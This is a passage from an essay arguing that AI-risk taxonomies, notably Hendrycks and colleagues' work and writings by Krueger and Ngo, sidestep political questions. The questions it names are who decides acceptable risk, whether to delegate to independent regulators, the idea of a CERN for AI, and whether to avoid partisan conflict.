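The third reply is that the taxonomies do propose political remedies. Hendrycks and colleagues can make this reply, but not everyone can. DeepMind's researchers set structural risks aside, and the 2026 report cannot be credited both with making political proposals and with making none. The proposals from Hendrycks and colleagues are fairly ambitious. They propose regulation and international agreements, and they write that private companies may never adequately account for the risks they impose on others, so "direct public control of general-purpose AI systems may eventually be necessary". They also suggest that countries might build advanced AI together in one project, as they study particle physics together at CERN, the laboratory near Geneva.

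This answers the complaint about omission better than the reply about drowning out does. Ownership of the technology is a plainly political subject, and the list includes it under its own name. Hendrycks and colleagues also write that if AI ever causes an existential catastrophe, the most likely reason will be that people failed to agree on ending the races. They therefore rank a political failure above every technical one as a likely cause.

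They also reject inevitability directly in the appendix, in reply to a question that supposes AI development seems unstoppable and that slowing it would take worldwide surveillance. They answer that training the most advanced systems takes so many specialized chips, and so much money, that only a few organizations can do it. Governments could track the chips much as they track uranium, without watching everybody. This answer conflicts with their claim that competition "compels" companies to rush, unless governments can stop a race that companies cannot stop by themselves.

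The remedies do much less about delegation, and may make it worse. Hendrycks and colleagues propose independent regulators, which are a sensible protection against the industry. But setting one up comes very close to what political scientists treat as the standard case of depoliticization, in which elected politicians hand a decision to an independent agency. Leighton recalls that Gordon Brown, as a British minister, liked to cite the independence he had given the Bank of England as proof of his democratic credentials. Leighton draws on Hay's book to distinguish giving power away to keep a matter out of politics from giving it away so that more people can take part in deciding.

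The same goes for a CERN for AI. Governments appoint the delegates to CERN's council, and citizens of the member states have no direct say in which experiments it runs. Few people mind, because a particle collider does not threaten their jobs. A joint AI project would be "public" in that states owned it, but a small group of officials and scientists would make the decisions. It would also give governments a tool that some people fear those in power will misuse.

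In the appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues say AI should develop slowly enough that existential risk becomes negligible, for example under 0.001 percent per century. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.001 percent chance of extinction amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, or 800 a year over the century. Suppose faster development would bring a cancer cure one year sooner and save 10 million lives. A person who counted only people now living might accept a one-time extinction risk of 0.1 percent for it, since that amounts to 8 million expected deaths. A person who also counted everybody who might be born later would refuse. Scientists may be able to estimate the risk and the benefit, but their training doesn't tell them whose lives to count. Somebody has to make that choice, yet the paper presents its figure as ordinary prudence.

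In another answer, Hendrycks and colleagues say that reasonable people disagree about morality and that AI systems should respect a range of values, perhaps by using democratic processes. But they also suggest that an AI could imitate a parliament, with different moral views represented inside it, and make decisions in real time. This might be a good way to design an assistant, but the parliament would have no voters, and critics who want people to have more say asked for nearly the reverse.

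A few additions to the proposal for regulators would do much to answer the charge. It could have an elected legislature set the acceptable level of risk, let workers and others affected by AI object before a system goes on sale, and allow the regulator to refuse permission altogether. Drug regulators can already refuse, and few people consider them unscientific for it. Hendrycks and colleagues come close when they say that companies should have to prove their systems safe, but they say much less about who would judge the proof.

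### Avoiding party quarrels

Some people deliberately keep politics out of the discussion because it divides the people who need to cooperate. In the comments under his own post, Krueger gave this reason for concentrating on human extinction, warning that the subject of lesser misdeeds "easily becomes too political, making coordination harder".

This argument for omission comes from one of the taxonomies' sharpest critics. But Krueger is still engaging in politics in Hay's sense, because he suggested to Byrnes a collective decision to give up dangerous technologies more or less indefinitely, and few collective decisions could be larger. He wants to avoid subjects on which people have already taken sides, so that they can agree on the one subject where he thinks their interests coincide.

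Ngo had a similar worry but responded in almost the opposite way. He expected Democrats to fear AI in too many hands and Republicans to fear it in too few, and he did not want AI safety to split into two coalitions along this line. Krueger would avoid a split by shortening the list, whereas Ngo lengthened it to cover both fears in one frame. His "misaligned coalitions" therefore include law-breaking corporations as well as terrorists. The danger of a party split is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it does not by itself justify leaving out companies or governments.

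The worry about partisan conflict is reasonable in the United States, where attitudes to climate change have followed party lines for decades and laws passed under one president are often undone under the next. Critics answer that avoiding conflict favors those who already hold power. A town council that refuses to discuss a planned quarry because the subject would divide residents allows the quarry to open. Companies are already building AI systems, so leaving out the question of whether they should has the same result as deciding it in their favor.

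*The Siren Song of AI Safety* draws a warning from Naomi Murakawa's book *The First Civil Right*, which argues that American liberals after the Second World War treated racial violence largely as a problem of unprofessional policing and courts. They pursued safety through better procedures and more federal support, and so helped to build the prison system that later held so many Black Americans. The parallel with AI is loose, since no one in the AI debate is proposing imprisonment. But the history shows how people who agree on a neutral word like "safety" can strengthen an institution without settling what it is for.

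Conflict does not always help the weaker side, though. AI companies can afford more lobbyists than their critics can, and a quarrel between the parties may end in deadlock, which also leaves the companies free to continue. The critics' argument is a reason not to stay silent, but it doesn't show that they would win a louder dispute.

Neutral language doesn't reliably prevent the dispute either. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo argues that the AI safety community is unusually power-seeking, and that others resist anyone they see seeking power. He uses the term descriptively, to mean that the community's plans depend on influencing what others do. The backlash he lists includes attacks on the movement's billionaire donors, on its wish to keep models unpublished, and over whose values AI would follow. All of these are complaints about who gets to decide. They came despite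 years of careful technical vocabulary, and perhaps partly because of it, since people tend to distrust a group that wants influence but talks only about engineering.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes another harm. After a violent attack, which the protest group PauseAI condemned "unequivocally", the article suggested that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of a technical community warning of extinction before it had built a broad coalition, which left frightened and angry people without an ordinary political outlet. One attack is slim evidence for a claim about a whole movement, and the attacker is responsible for the attack. Still, people who tell the public that a technology may kill everyone, but avoid discussing what voters can do about it, should not expect the public to stay calm.
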